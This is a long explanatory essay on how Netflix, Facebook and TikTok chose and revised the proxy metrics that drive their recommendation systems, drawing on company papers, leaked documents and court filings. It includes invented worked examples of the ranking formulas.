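Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommender influenced the choice of about 80 per cent of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest, and that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year.

They showed no calculation for either figure. The 80 per cent appears to measure where viewing started, not how much viewing would vanish without recommendations. The billion dollars rests on their statement that years of work had cut monthly cancellations by several percentage points, so that Netflix had fewer members to replace. A rough check makes it plausible. With 65 million members, a cut of one percentage point would save 650,000 subscriptions a month, or 7.8 million a year. A billion dollars would then be about $130 per saved subscription, a little over a year's fees at the time. But nobody outside Netflix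 can check how much of the fall in cancellations came from recommendations rather than better programmes.

### Why retention is hard to use

The same success made further progress difficult to measure. Monthly cancellations were in the low single digits as a percentage, and many came from failed payments, which no recommendation could prevent. For two equal groups, the smallest difference in retention that Netflix could distinguish from chance is roughly:

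difference = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of members who stay and n is the number of members in each group. If half the members stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2 million members per group. If 97 per cent stay, about 220,000 per group are enough, but the improvement is much harder to achieve because it means preventing one in every thirty cancellations.

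Retention is even less useful for training a model. A renewal comes weeks after most of the recommendations that might have influenced it, and it reflects everything the household watched. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call retention their "north star" but consider it impractical to optimise alone. They train the recommender on a proxy reward instead, a score for each recommendation based on what the member did with it:

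r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

The simplest reward is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues warn that optimising too heavily for plays promotes clickbait, so they also count whether the member finished the title and liked it. Finishing a series can take weeks, and many members never give a thumbs up or down. Netflix therefore predicts the missing responses from what the member has done so far, and calculates the reward from the observed and predicted responses together. Engineers revise the reward by repeatedly proposing a better definition, training a recommender on it and running a live test.

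Sometimes a better model scores higher on the proxy reward while live measures of satisfaction stay flat or fall. Steck and colleagues had seen the same problem when they introduced deep learning. Even very large gains on past data sometimes failed to carry over to members. Pan and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward rather than the model. A stronger model can exploit cases where the proxy diverges from satisfaction, which a weaker model may never find. Netflix therefore has to keep correcting its proxy as its models improve, and this is a form of proxy drift that it can observe.

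### Choosing a proxy from past tests

Netflix also needs proxies to decide which changes to release. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is misleading to choose a short-term metric because it rose whenever retention did in past tests. Keen viewers both watch more and cancel less, so if chance puts a few more of them in one group, viewing and retention will both look better there even when the change did nothing. Across many small tests, this makes the two metrics seem more closely linked than they are.

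Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* by splitting the members of each past test. They used one part to pick the winning version and another to measure its effect on the long-term outcome, so that the luck that helped a version win did not also inflate its measured effect. Over 123 Netflix tests, they estimated that a new proxy and release rule would have produced about 33 per cent more long-term gain than the old one. The p-values of 0.07 to 0.09 were slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but the change was cheap and Netflix adopted it.

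Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, then addressed what to do when the proxy and the long-term outcome disagree. Chou combines the estimated effects on both:

decision score = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star)

The value of a lies between 0 and 1. It rises with the quality of the proxy and falls towards 0 as the test gets larger, so in a very large test the decision depends almost entirely on the north star. Netflix has used the method in one of its testing programmes. Few platform owners have such an explicit rule for when to stop relying on a proxy.

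### A title's appeal and the effect of recommending it

None of this shows how much recommendations change what people watch, because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the user's existing tastes, using data on 2 million US users and about 7,000 titles. Its model gives each title a value for each user, based on what the user has watched before, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The paper estimates that bonus from the small random variations that Netflix puts into its recommendations in order to learn. In an experiment that showed some kinds of title more often, the model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

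They used the model to simulate replacing the 2025 recommender with simpler ones.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. Even random recommendations would reduce Netflix's engagement by 16 per cent, far less than one might expect from the 80 per cent figure. These estimates come from simulations that assume users would go on trusting a worse recommender, so the real losses would probably be larger. The matrix factorization model was also a basic, untuned version.

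Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how likely users are to play a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how likely an average user is to play it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of the difference arises because the users Netflix chose were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42 per cent comes from their stronger response to the recommendation, and only 7 per cent from the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. Recommending a title to an average user still roughly triples the chance that they play it. An owner could therefore raise a title's audience considerably by recommending it to everyone, though each recommendation would achieve less than a well-targeted one.

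A live experiment supports the finding that better targeting increases viewing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025. Netflix left one group's recommender unchanged for 60 days and gave the other group every improvement released in that time. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of days with a play by 0.21 per cent, and they moved viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

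Members played more titles and gave 0.57 per cent more positive thumbs in total, but a slightly smaller share of plays earned one. Aridor and colleagues suggest that members cared less about the extra titles. The main results do not include cancellations. Zielnicki and colleagues likewise decline to say how much better off recommendations make viewers.

### A new purpose or a better measure?

Netflix's business goal stayed much the same. It already depended on monthly fees in the DVD years, and predicting star ratings was an early, indirect way of keeping customers happy enough to pay. Retention is closer to that goal, and the company has repeatedly revised its proxies when they failed to track it. On an investor call transcribed by MarketBeat (2024), co-chief executive Ted Sarandos similarly defended Netflix's focus on viewing as the best single indicator of satisfaction and an early sign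 of retention.

More has changed for viewers. A recommender that predicts ratings promotes films they will think well of, while one trained on plays and renewals promotes what they will watch and keep paying for. Netflix decided to give behaviour more weight than ratings where the two differ, as with the admired documentary and the silly film. Retention can't show whether that was right, because members may renew out of habit or for a single series and still wish they had spent their evenings differently.

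Netflix has also added goals of its own. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a new recommender built on a language model, which improved the company's core metric by 0.006 per cent in a four-week test. Its training gives extra weight to behaviour that predicts long-term satisfaction, but also adjusts the balance between films, series, games, live events and podcasts to meet business objectives. Subscriptions still bring in most of Netflix's revenue, but advertising accounted for over $1.5 billion of about $45.2 billion in 2025 (Netflix, *2026 Proxy Statement and Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, 2026). An extra hour of viewing can now earn Netflix advertising money even if it does nothing to keep the viewer subscribed, which weakens the 2015 argument that revenue and value to members are nearly the same thing.

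## Facebook: the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, changed the goal of the News Feed teams from helping users find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. The company turned this goal into a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which awarded points for likes, comments, reshares and other responses to a post. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so nobody could overrule his choice.

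Outsiders can follow what happened next because Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed many internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published the first account of the metric's effects, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, in the Wall Street Journal. Many of the documents are employees' posts to colleagues, and Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that journalists had been naive about the role of such posts inside the company. These posts are good evidence of what staff found and proposed, but weaker evidence of why executives made their decisions.

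### From EdgeRank to predicted interactions

EdgeRank, Facebook's hand-written formula of 2010, scored an item by its type, its age and the user's closeness to the poster, which depended on such things as whether the two had recently interacted. By 2018 machine learning had replaced most of this. Narayanan, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pieced the new formula together from the leaked documents and Facebook's public statements:

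score = closeness to the poster × weighted sum of the predicted interactions

Narayanan thinks Facebook kept the closeness factor to favour friends and family even where this reduced engagement in the short term. The factor otherwise looks redundant, since a model that predicts interactions should learn without help that a user responds more to friends than to brands. If Narayanan is right, the closeness factor served the stated purpose of the change, while the weights promoted any post that drew the right kinds of response, whoever wrote it.

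### The public reason and the internal one

Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that contact with other people improves well-being and that passively watching videos or reading articles may not. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher. Publishers and businesses would lose reach because space in the feed is limited. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

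Facebook also made the change because staff feared that users might eventually stop coming. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people's posts about their own lives had been declining for years. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they settled on video and other professional content as a likely cause.

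One employee suggested a different cause of the decline in a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" (released in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). A good ranking system hides posts from people a user has little in common with, so accepting them as friends has no downside. The employee argued that this made friendship on Facebook less meaningful and discouraged personal posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, ranking itself had caused part of the decline, and new weights could do little about it.

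Zuckerberg saw no conflict between the two reasons. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes him as saying that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively.

### How Facebook set the weights

Facebook built the first version in little more than a month at the end of 2017, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's account of the documents. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to estimate how much each encouraged people to post again.

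These methods measure different things, since a comment can provoke somebody into posting again without meaning much to them. They also gave Facebook a reason for caution about reshares. Many users placed a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Facebook still gave some reshares its highest weight. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

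| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. A reshare therefore counted 30 times as much as a like only if the sharer added something to it. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures for likes, reactions, comments and reshares, but different ones for event replies.

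Facebook used the points to count interactions that had already taken place. On Narayanan's reconstruction, it ranked posts by applying the same weights to predicted ones. Here are two invented posts, a friend's holiday photo and a story about a political row:

| Response | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: score | Story: chance | Story: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
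| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.35 | | 1.13 |

If friends posted both, the story scores about three times as much as the photo, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. If a stranger posted the story, the factor of 0.3 cuts its score to 0.34, just below the photo's. But if a friend then reshares the story and the formula treats the friend as the poster, the reduction no longer applies and the score returns to 1.13. Reshares could therefore let public content avoid the reduction that was supposed to favour friends.

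### Less time, more users

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. At the end of January, Facebook (2018) announced that it had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. The company attributed this fall to changes it had made in the last quarter of 2017, mainly to show fewer viral videos, so the figure does not measure the effect of the new metric. Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* puts the reduction at about 5 per cent, which is about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

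Accounts disagree about how MSI itself affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz cites an internal research note from November 2019, which recorded that in 2018 the metric had raised revenue, the number of daily users and the time users spent looking at their News Feeds. Both accounts could be true if people spent longer in the feed and less time on videos elsewhere in the app. The two accounts mostly agree on retention. Tests in August 2018 showed that the metric had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, which Facebook cared about more than time spent.

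The evidence that users benefited is weak. Cunningham and colleagues list the results of Facebook's own tests. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a holdout group that had not had it for six months. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. The well-being result means little by itself, because ranking changes rarely affect such a broad measure. But Facebook also asked whether the feed showed users the people who were important to them, which is close to what Zuckerberg had promised. The effect on that measure was barely significant or not significant.

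In some countries the metric failed even by the company's commercial standards. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits nearly as much as better ranking of public content would.

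### Gains for divisive posts

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking favoured divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that white people are "guilty of saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

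Peretti had a commercial interest, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year. Other publishers lost more, including Breitbart, which lost 46 per cent. But a Facebook researcher checked part of his complaint that November and found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The finding did not show that MSI had caused this pattern.

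The stronger evidence that people had changed what they posted came from political parties. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that a party in Poland said 80 per cent of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These accounts are more credible than an ordinary complaint about lost reach because the parties were admitting to something that reflects badly on them, though they also had reasons to blame Facebook for their own conduct. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after autumn 2017, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence, but this is harder to attribute to the algorithm because the clashes over Catalan independence just before then may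 have contributed.

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent". One term in the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", made this worse. It raised a post's ranking if the models predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore appear near the top of a user's feed because of how other people were likely to respond to it.

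Facebook had also made each emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017, before MSI, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling than tapping "like". *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's framing, because Facebook had given all the new emojis the same weight, not just the angry one. Each week users gave 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes, so even at five points each the angry reactions were worth only about 3 per cent as much as the likes, and could make a large difference only to posts that attracted many of them.

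### The corrections

Facebook already demoted harmful posts by cutting their scores, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so those posts would still be at the top of any feed after their scores were halved.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five likes to four, and in 2019 staff proposed a further cut for the emojis most common on toxic posts. Managers dropped the plan at the last minute because they did not want to treat some emotions as worth less than others. In spring 2020 Facebook removed the downstream term for posts about politics, public affairs and health, after tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content.

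Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, explains why some staff wanted to remove the downstream term for every kind of post. In many countries at risk of violence, the software that identified civic posts missed a lot of them, so a correction limited to posts identified as civic would not reach the rest. The plan was to try three measures for a month on small groups of users in these countries. One dropped the downstream term altogether, another slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and the third demoted posts that had passed through two or more reshares. Staff also thought such measures were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts.

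In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a wider correction to Zuckerberg. He was willing to test it, but she told colleagues afterwards that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

In 2020, Facebook also cut the weights of reshares and emoji reactions to 1.5. That September it set the angry reaction to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to 2, and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and Merrill and Oremus report that users' level of activity did not change.

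The weight for comments stayed high. If a significant comment was still worth 30, the photo in the example above would now score 0.28 and the political story 0.71, still two and a half times as much. Comments would make up 85 per cent of the story's score, up from 53 per cent. Narayanan suspects that the correction backfired because comments still counted for so much and divisive posts reliably attract them. The leaked documents contain no test of his suspicion, and it is hard to judge without data because the correction narrows the story's lead over the photo but also raises posts that draw comments relative to posts that draw reshares.

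In 2021 Facebook went further with civic posts and removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. This was a much larger concession than adjusting the weights again, because the company no longer accepted comments and shares as a proxy for the value of civic posts.

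### "Bad for the world"

Facebook also looked for a measure of harm that did not depend on engagement. It asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to predict the answers. Cunningham and colleagues date the survey to 2020, and Narayanan dates the models to early 2021. According to former employees, the company chose this question partly because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, so it could justify demoting misinformation with its users' judgment instead of its own.

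The first model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook replaced it with a weaker version. The company had a measure independent of its metric and, when it saw the two conflict, gave up part of the reduction in objectionable posts.

It is uncertain whether the loss of visits would have lasted. The holdout group with fewer quality terms was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. A test of the "bad for the world" model might also have reversed if Facebook had run it for long enough. But there is good reason to think it might not have. The holdout result came mostly from clickbait and ad farms, which disappoint the people who click on them. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham distinguishes this low-quality material from sensitive material, such as hate speech and partisan attacks. He writes that sensitive material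 often keeps users coming back and that many users say they want it. If the model mainly removed sensitive material, Facebook may have had to accept fewer visits permanently in order to keep using it.

### Facebook's replies and the outside evidence

Facebook disputes that MSI was a major change. A spokeswoman told Metz that comments, likes and shares had counted before 2018, that the metric was based on much research, and that the company had run three tests of it at various strengths before launch. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook employs an integrity team to limit the damage.

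In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021, Facebook argued that polarisation in the US had been growing for decades before social media, and that it had fallen in several countries where Facebook was popular. The company conceded that prioritising posts from friends and family made users more likely to see those of a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but said one platform's ranking change could not explain the divisions in a whole society.

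That last point is right, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower accusation. They had written that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties were responding to the reward. This could be true even if the ranking had no measurable effect on national opinion.

Independent research supports the mechanism they described. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which posts about political opponents got about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own side. In a study of Mexican news on Facebook, stories that drew many more angry reactions also drew 21 per cent more reshares. If divisive posts attract extra shares, a formula that gives shares a high weight will tend to promote them. But neither study compares Facebook before and after January 2018, so neither shows how much the new weights strengthened an existing tendency.

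The opposing evidence mostly concerns opinions. Researchers worked with Meta on experiments during the 2020 US election, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the results. One paper found that reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs. Another found that sources which share a user's politics are common on Facebook but do not polarise. These results count against the claim that reshares turned users against each other, at least over a few months. They do not refute the complaint about divisive posts, and the finding that reshares amplify political news lends it some support. The experiments also took place after Facebook had begun to correct the formula.

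Outsiders have the same difficulty with Facebook's later changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 study of reactions to news pages, notes that few tests separate the algorithm's effect from changes in the amount news publishers post and in how users engage with other content.

### Technical failures and executives' choices

Some of these problems were failures of engineering or knowledge. Nobody had decided that scores should have no upper limit or that the software should miss civic posts in Myanmar or Ethiopia. Staff also did not know how publishers would react. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Narayanan also uses the case to show how little engineers control. A test on a sample of users could not have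 warned the engineers, because a party would not rewrite its campaign for a feed that only a few of its supporters saw.

Facebook chose to rush, however, and to give reshares a high weight after surveys had found that users did not value them much. Executives also kept counting an angry reaction as four likes until 2020, although researchers had linked the reaction to misinformation in 2019. They had been reluctant to value some emotions below others. When they cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, user activity did not fall.

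Zuckerberg's condition for the wider correction, that it cause no material loss of MSI, mattered more than any of these. Researchers had told him that some of the interactions MSI counted were harmful, so a correction that worked would remove some of them and lower MSI. He was therefore judging repairs to a faulty metric by that same metric. In India, Facebook had departed from the metric within months when the number of daily users was falling. It did not do the same for political posts everywhere until 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol and after surveys in which users asked for less politics.

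## TikTok: the objective in the leaked "Algo 101" document

TikTok, the short-video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance, plays one video after another in a feed called "For You". Users search for or choose little of what they see, so the ranking has more influence than it does on YouTube or Netflix. In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal document that explained the ranking's purpose. TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written the document, reportedly titled "TikTok Algo 101", for non-technical colleagues. An employee leaked it out of concern that the app was pushing people towards sad videos and material that could encourage self-harm.

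TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine. But the Times did not release a copy, and Gizmodo could not find one, so the public knows it only through Smith's article.

### From daily users to a formula

The document links a company-wide goal to the terms of a ranking formula, a link that platforms seldom explain to outsiders. TikTok's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. Smith reported that the company had chosen two closely related metrics to serve that goal, retention and time spent. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a flowchart in which both metrics are driven by likes, comments and other interactions, and by the quality of the videos, which TikTok judged by how often creators upload and whether they can make money.

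The document also lists four aims: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". The names suggest that TikTok wanted to weigh a viewer's enjoyment now against their loyalty later, and both against the interests of creators and the company. The formula that Smith published contains only the viewer's immediate responses:

score = (Plike × Vlike) + (Pcomment × Vcomment) + (Eplaytime × Vplaytime) + (Pplay × Vplay)

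The engineers called this formula "highly simplified" and wrote that the real equation was much more complicated but followed the same logic. The real equation may therefore include terms that this one omits. For example, Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* lists shares among the inputs, but this formula leaves them out.

Smith's article did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick* infers that P is the predicted chance that this user will like, comment on or play the video, and that E is the estimated time they will spend watching it. V would then be the value TikTok places on each response, which makes the formula an ordinary weighted sum. Gizmodo instead thought the inputs included the video's length and the number of likes and comments it already has. That is less plausible, because those numbers are the same for every viewer and could not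 produce a personal feed. The "play" term is harder to explain, since videos in the feed start automatically. Perhaps TikTok counts a play only after some minimum time.

An invented example shows the formula at work on two videos, with play time in seconds.

| Response | Value (V) | Magic trick: prediction | Magic trick: score | Cooking clip: prediction | Cooking clip: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
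| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Play time | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Play | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Total | | | 1.55 | | 1.27 |

The magic trick ranks above the cooking clip because the user would probably watch it for longer, even though they are less likely to play it, like it or comment on it. The cooking clip would rank higher only if the value of a second of watch time fell below 0.015.

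Nobody outside TikTok knows the real values. Earlier in 2021 the Wall Street Journal had tried to work out what mattered most by creating more than 100 automated accounts, each with an invented age, location and interests. TikTok identified most of those interests in under two hours. The Journal concluded that time spent on a video, repeat viewings and pauses counted most. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than the bots did. The objection is fair regarding what appeared in the bots' feeds, but it does not account for how quickly the app learned from viewing alone.

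Guillaume Chaslot, a data scientist who reviewed the experiment, said that such a system finds what will make a person watch, which may not be what they enjoy most. YouTube had the same problem when it optimised for watch time, and added surveys. TikTok's published formula has no term for what viewers think of a video afterwards, unless a like counts as one.

### Corrections against boredom

If TikTok always showed the videos with the highest scores, a user who liked magic tricks might see nothing else. The engineers expected such a user to "get bored and close the app", according to the passage quoted in The Verge Today's *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021).

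Suppose ten magic tricks score 1.55 each and ten cooking clips score 1.27 each. The formula ranks the ten tricks first. If the user gets bored and leaves after five, the scores of the videos they saw add up to 7.75. If a mix of five tricks and five cooking clips would have kept them watching all ten, the total would have been 14.10. The mixed feed has a lower average score but would increase time spent, and probably retention too. The formula doesn't capture this because it scores each video separately, while boredom depends on the sequence. A model that accounted for what the user had just watched could predict a shorter play time for the sixth trick, but the simplified formula would still have no term for closing the app.

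The engineers described several remedies, including a daily limit on videos with the same tag, a lower score for categories the user had already watched that day, and a "forced recommendation" that puts something new in the feed even though other videos score higher. These remedies give up some of the score to get users to come back, which is evidence that TikTok did not regard predicted likes and play time as an adequate proxy for whether they would.

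The engineers also suggested showing more videos from creators the user had watched before. Popular Science presents this as another answer to boredom, but it can also bore users. In TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'*, the journalist Lance Ulanoff complained of getting five or six videos by one storyteller in a single session, and said he usually then took a break from them. This is one user's experience, but it shows how a correction can fail when it relies on the same past behaviour as the score.

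TikTok also lowered the scores of videos that explicitly asked viewers for likes. Such requests are a simple form of proxy drift. The published summaries describe some of these measures as proposals, so TikTok may not have been using all of them in 2021.

Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the method "traditional stuff". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him crediting TikTok's success to its huge volume of data, its engaged users and their willingness to watch whatever the app recommends. Short videos also help, because a user can respond to many more of them in an hour than to long ones. If McAuley is right, a rival could copy the formula and gain little.

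### The screen-time tool

Smith wrote that people sometimes describe TikTok as an addiction, and European regulators have since taken up that concern. In October 2024, fourteen US attorneys general sued the company over harm to young people. Kentucky's complaint quoted internal TikTok documents. The state had meant to black out the quotations, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could still copy the hidden text, and NPR published much of it.

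Some of the papers concerned a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after a set time, by default 60 minutes a day. In TikTok's tests, it cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the aim was to contribute to daily active users and retention, the same goals as in the 2021 document. According to the complaint, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company.

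TikTok replied that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. The state's lawyers did choose passages that helped their case, and one manager's remark need not be company policy. The test result is harder to dismiss, because TikTok had measured the tool's effect on time spent and knew it was very small. Yet the complaint alleges that the company did not return to the problem. A tool that worked as parents might expect would have lowered one of the two metrics TikTok had chosen to raise.

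### Videos that staff promote by hand

TikTok's staff can also bypass the formula and promote videos manually. In January 2023 Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that staff pick videos and boost them until they reach a certain number of views, a practice employees called "heating". According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1 to 2 per cent of all daily views. TikTok said that it promoted some videos to vary the feed and introduce new creators, and that these videos made up about 0.002 per cent of videos in For You feeds. Both figures can be true if a few promoted videos get a very large number of views.

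Heating serves "creator value" and "platform value" more directly than the formula does. TikTok used it to attract influencers and brands by giving them an audience. Some employees misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them, so it gave power to the staff with access as well as to the owner. Even if heating accounts for 2 per cent of views, the ranking system determines the rest. But heating matters more than that share suggests, because it lets the company guarantee a particular person an audience, which no choice of weights can do.

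Kentucky's complaint alleges that TikTok changed its algorithm to show fewer "not attractive subjects" after an internal report found many of them in the feed. If this is true, the company favoured some kinds of content over others, whereas Narayanan believes platform engineers generally want to be neutral between them.

### Who controls the algorithm for US users

A 2024 US law banned TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American app. It also prohibited "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between the two afterwards. After several delays, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced in January 2026 that it had taken charge of the app's security, US data and content moderation. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, just under the law's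 limit of 20 per cent, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven seats on the board.

The new owners did not get every part of the business. The most valuable part is the algorithm, and the Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* pointed out that the announcement did not explicitly say who owned it. A month earlier, in the Reuters explainer *What is so special about TikTok’s algorithm?*, the former US security official Rush Doshi was unsure whether ByteDance was transferring the algorithm, licensing it or keeping control of it. Later accounts describe the arrangement as a licence.

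| Function | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating it on US data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Moderation and safety policy | The joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | The US companies of TikTok's global business, which ByteDance controls |
| Choice of objective and weights | Not stated in the announcement |

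The US government maintains that the joint venture is in control. In his executive order of September 2025, President Trump had promised to put the operation of the algorithm under the new company. In July 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the venture functions independently of ByteDance and that federal employees may therefore use the app on official devices. The opinion's summary states that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but its evidence was a letter from the venture's own general counsel, which described retraining, testing and updating as still under way.

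*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit against the government, gives a very different account. Two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee allege that the US company still shares machine-learning models, software and staff with ByteDance, has too few engineers to run the app alone, and approves new features jointly with its former parent. These allegations are unproven, and all three people say the deal cost them money. But TikTok told the same court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. It had a reason to exaggerate, because it was arguing that a sale was impossible.

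In *Letter to TikTok USDS*, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the venture in May which models it would retrain, on what data and by when. He complained that it had disclosed little about this in the four months since the deal. He also doubted that reviewing the code would reveal manipulation. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines, and Oracle had once estimated that a review would take three years. Fortune (2026) noted that the arrangement looked much like one ByteDance had proposed years before.

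Retraining is also different from choosing a new objective. In the 2021 formula, training on US data changes the predictions, P and E. A retrained model might predict that the viewer above would watch the magic trick for 15 seconds instead of 20. The values, V, and the goal of adding daily users would stay the same unless somebody changed them. The venture's power to "update" the algorithm may include changing these values, but without the terms of the licence outsiders cannot tell whether it needs ByteDance's agreement. ByteDance still has an interest in how long Americans watch, because it kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

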